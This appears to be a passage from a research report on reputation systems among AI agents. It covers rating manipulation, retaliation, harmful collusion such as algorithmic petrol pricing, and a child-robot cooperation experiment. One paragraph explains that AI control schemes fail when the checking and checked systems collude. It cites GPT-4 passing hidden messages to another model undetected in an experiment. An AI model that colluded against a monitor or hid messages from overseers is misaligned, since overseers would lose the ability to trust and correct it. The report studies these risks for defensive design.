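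A plain average of ratings also repeats the main fault of image scoring, because a known defector can give a low score to an agent that refused to cooperate with it. The registry stores the reviewer's address, so a better scoring service could check the reviewer's record and give complaints from defectors less weight.

The registry has continued to grow. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 505,567 feedback submissions from only 21,872 addresses by 1 September 2026.

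Another defence is to limit how much an attacker can gain from a false reputation. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a global score does not limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting it. It proposes limiting payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to each part of the network. For example, if three honest agents each trust an attacker's group with $10, the group can draw on $30 of trust, whether it contains two identities or 2,000.

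### Honest reviewers who stay silent

Genuine reviewers can also distort reputations by withholding negative feedback. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave it, apparently because they feared getting negative feedback in return. One buyer received a cheque for more than the purchase price, with a request not to post a negative comment. A platform can reduce the fear of retaliation by publishing both parties' reports at the same time.

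A reputation system can also reward reviewers for honesty when it cannot check the facts. Hammond and colleagues mention peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a reviewer according to how its report compares with those of others who saw the same agent. But reviewers who agree in advance on a false report can also earn the reward, so these methods still need independent reviewers.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

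Cooperation, which this report has so far treated as desirable, can harm outsiders. Suppose each act of help also reduces an outsider's payoff by 6. The donor and recipient still gain 4 between them, but the three together lose 2. A reputation system that counted only the views of donors and recipients would reward this behaviour.

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their main example is the German petrol market, where many stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28 per cent after adoption. The algorithms apparently learned to keep prices high without any reputation system. Shared reputations could make such collusion more stable, since sellers could refuse to deal with any agent that cut its prices.

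Collusion can also undermine safety, because many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another and fail if the two cooperate. An agent that inspects others should therefore not depend on their ratings. Reading the agents' messages is not enough to detect collusion. In one experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26 per cent of the time.

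Operators can let customers and other affected outsiders help determine agents' reputations, and avoid sharing ratings among direct competitors. They should also track prices and harm to third parties, because harmful cooperation raises the agents' cooperation rate just as useful cooperation does.

### People and machines together

People may not respond to an agent's reputation as other agents do. Neto and colleagues tested this with children aged 8 to 10 and a small robot. Each player started with three LEGO bricks. If both played their bricks, each ended up with five. A player who kept the bricks still had three, and one who played them while the other player kept theirs lost all three. Each child watched the robot play with another child before playing with it.

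Of the 58 children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81 per cent cooperated with it. Of the 58 who had seen it refuse, 36 per cent did. The gap of 45 percentage points shows that the children's choices depended on the robot's record, but not that they were rewarding or punishing it. The game is a stag hunt, in which a child does best to cooperate if the robot is more than 60 per cent likely to cooperate. Children who only expected the robot to repeat its earlier choice would therefore have behaved the same way. All the children came from one school, and a researcher controlled the robot.

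Neto and colleagues then simulated learning algorithms playing against a long series of partners who responded as the children had. An algorithm that always cooperates earns 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 per round, against 3 for one that always refuses. But an algorithm's first cooperation after a refusal earns only 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 on average, because the next partner has just seen it refuse. The algorithms did not keep track of their own last action, so they could assign too low a value to cooperation because of a penalty caused by the earlier refusal.

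Two of the learning algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB1, cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time. ε-greedy usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and UCB1 adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling, which chooses at random according to its current beliefs about each action, cooperated about 60 per cent of the time. The comparison favours ε-greedy and UCB1, because the researchers had tuned their settings to produce as much cooperation as possible.

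Whether a robot should always cooperate also depends on the game. In this stag hunt, a child who knows that the robot will cooperate earns five bricks by cooperating and three by refusing. In a donation game, a child who knew this would earn more by refusing. Results with always-cooperating bots in groups of adults are mixed, perhaps partly because the groups started with different levels of cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues suggest using basins of attraction to study how newcomers with fixed strategies change a group's outcome. A few bots could move a group into the cooperative basin if it is already near the edge, but would have little effect on a group far from it. Experimenters could check this by measuring how much each group cooperates before the bots join.
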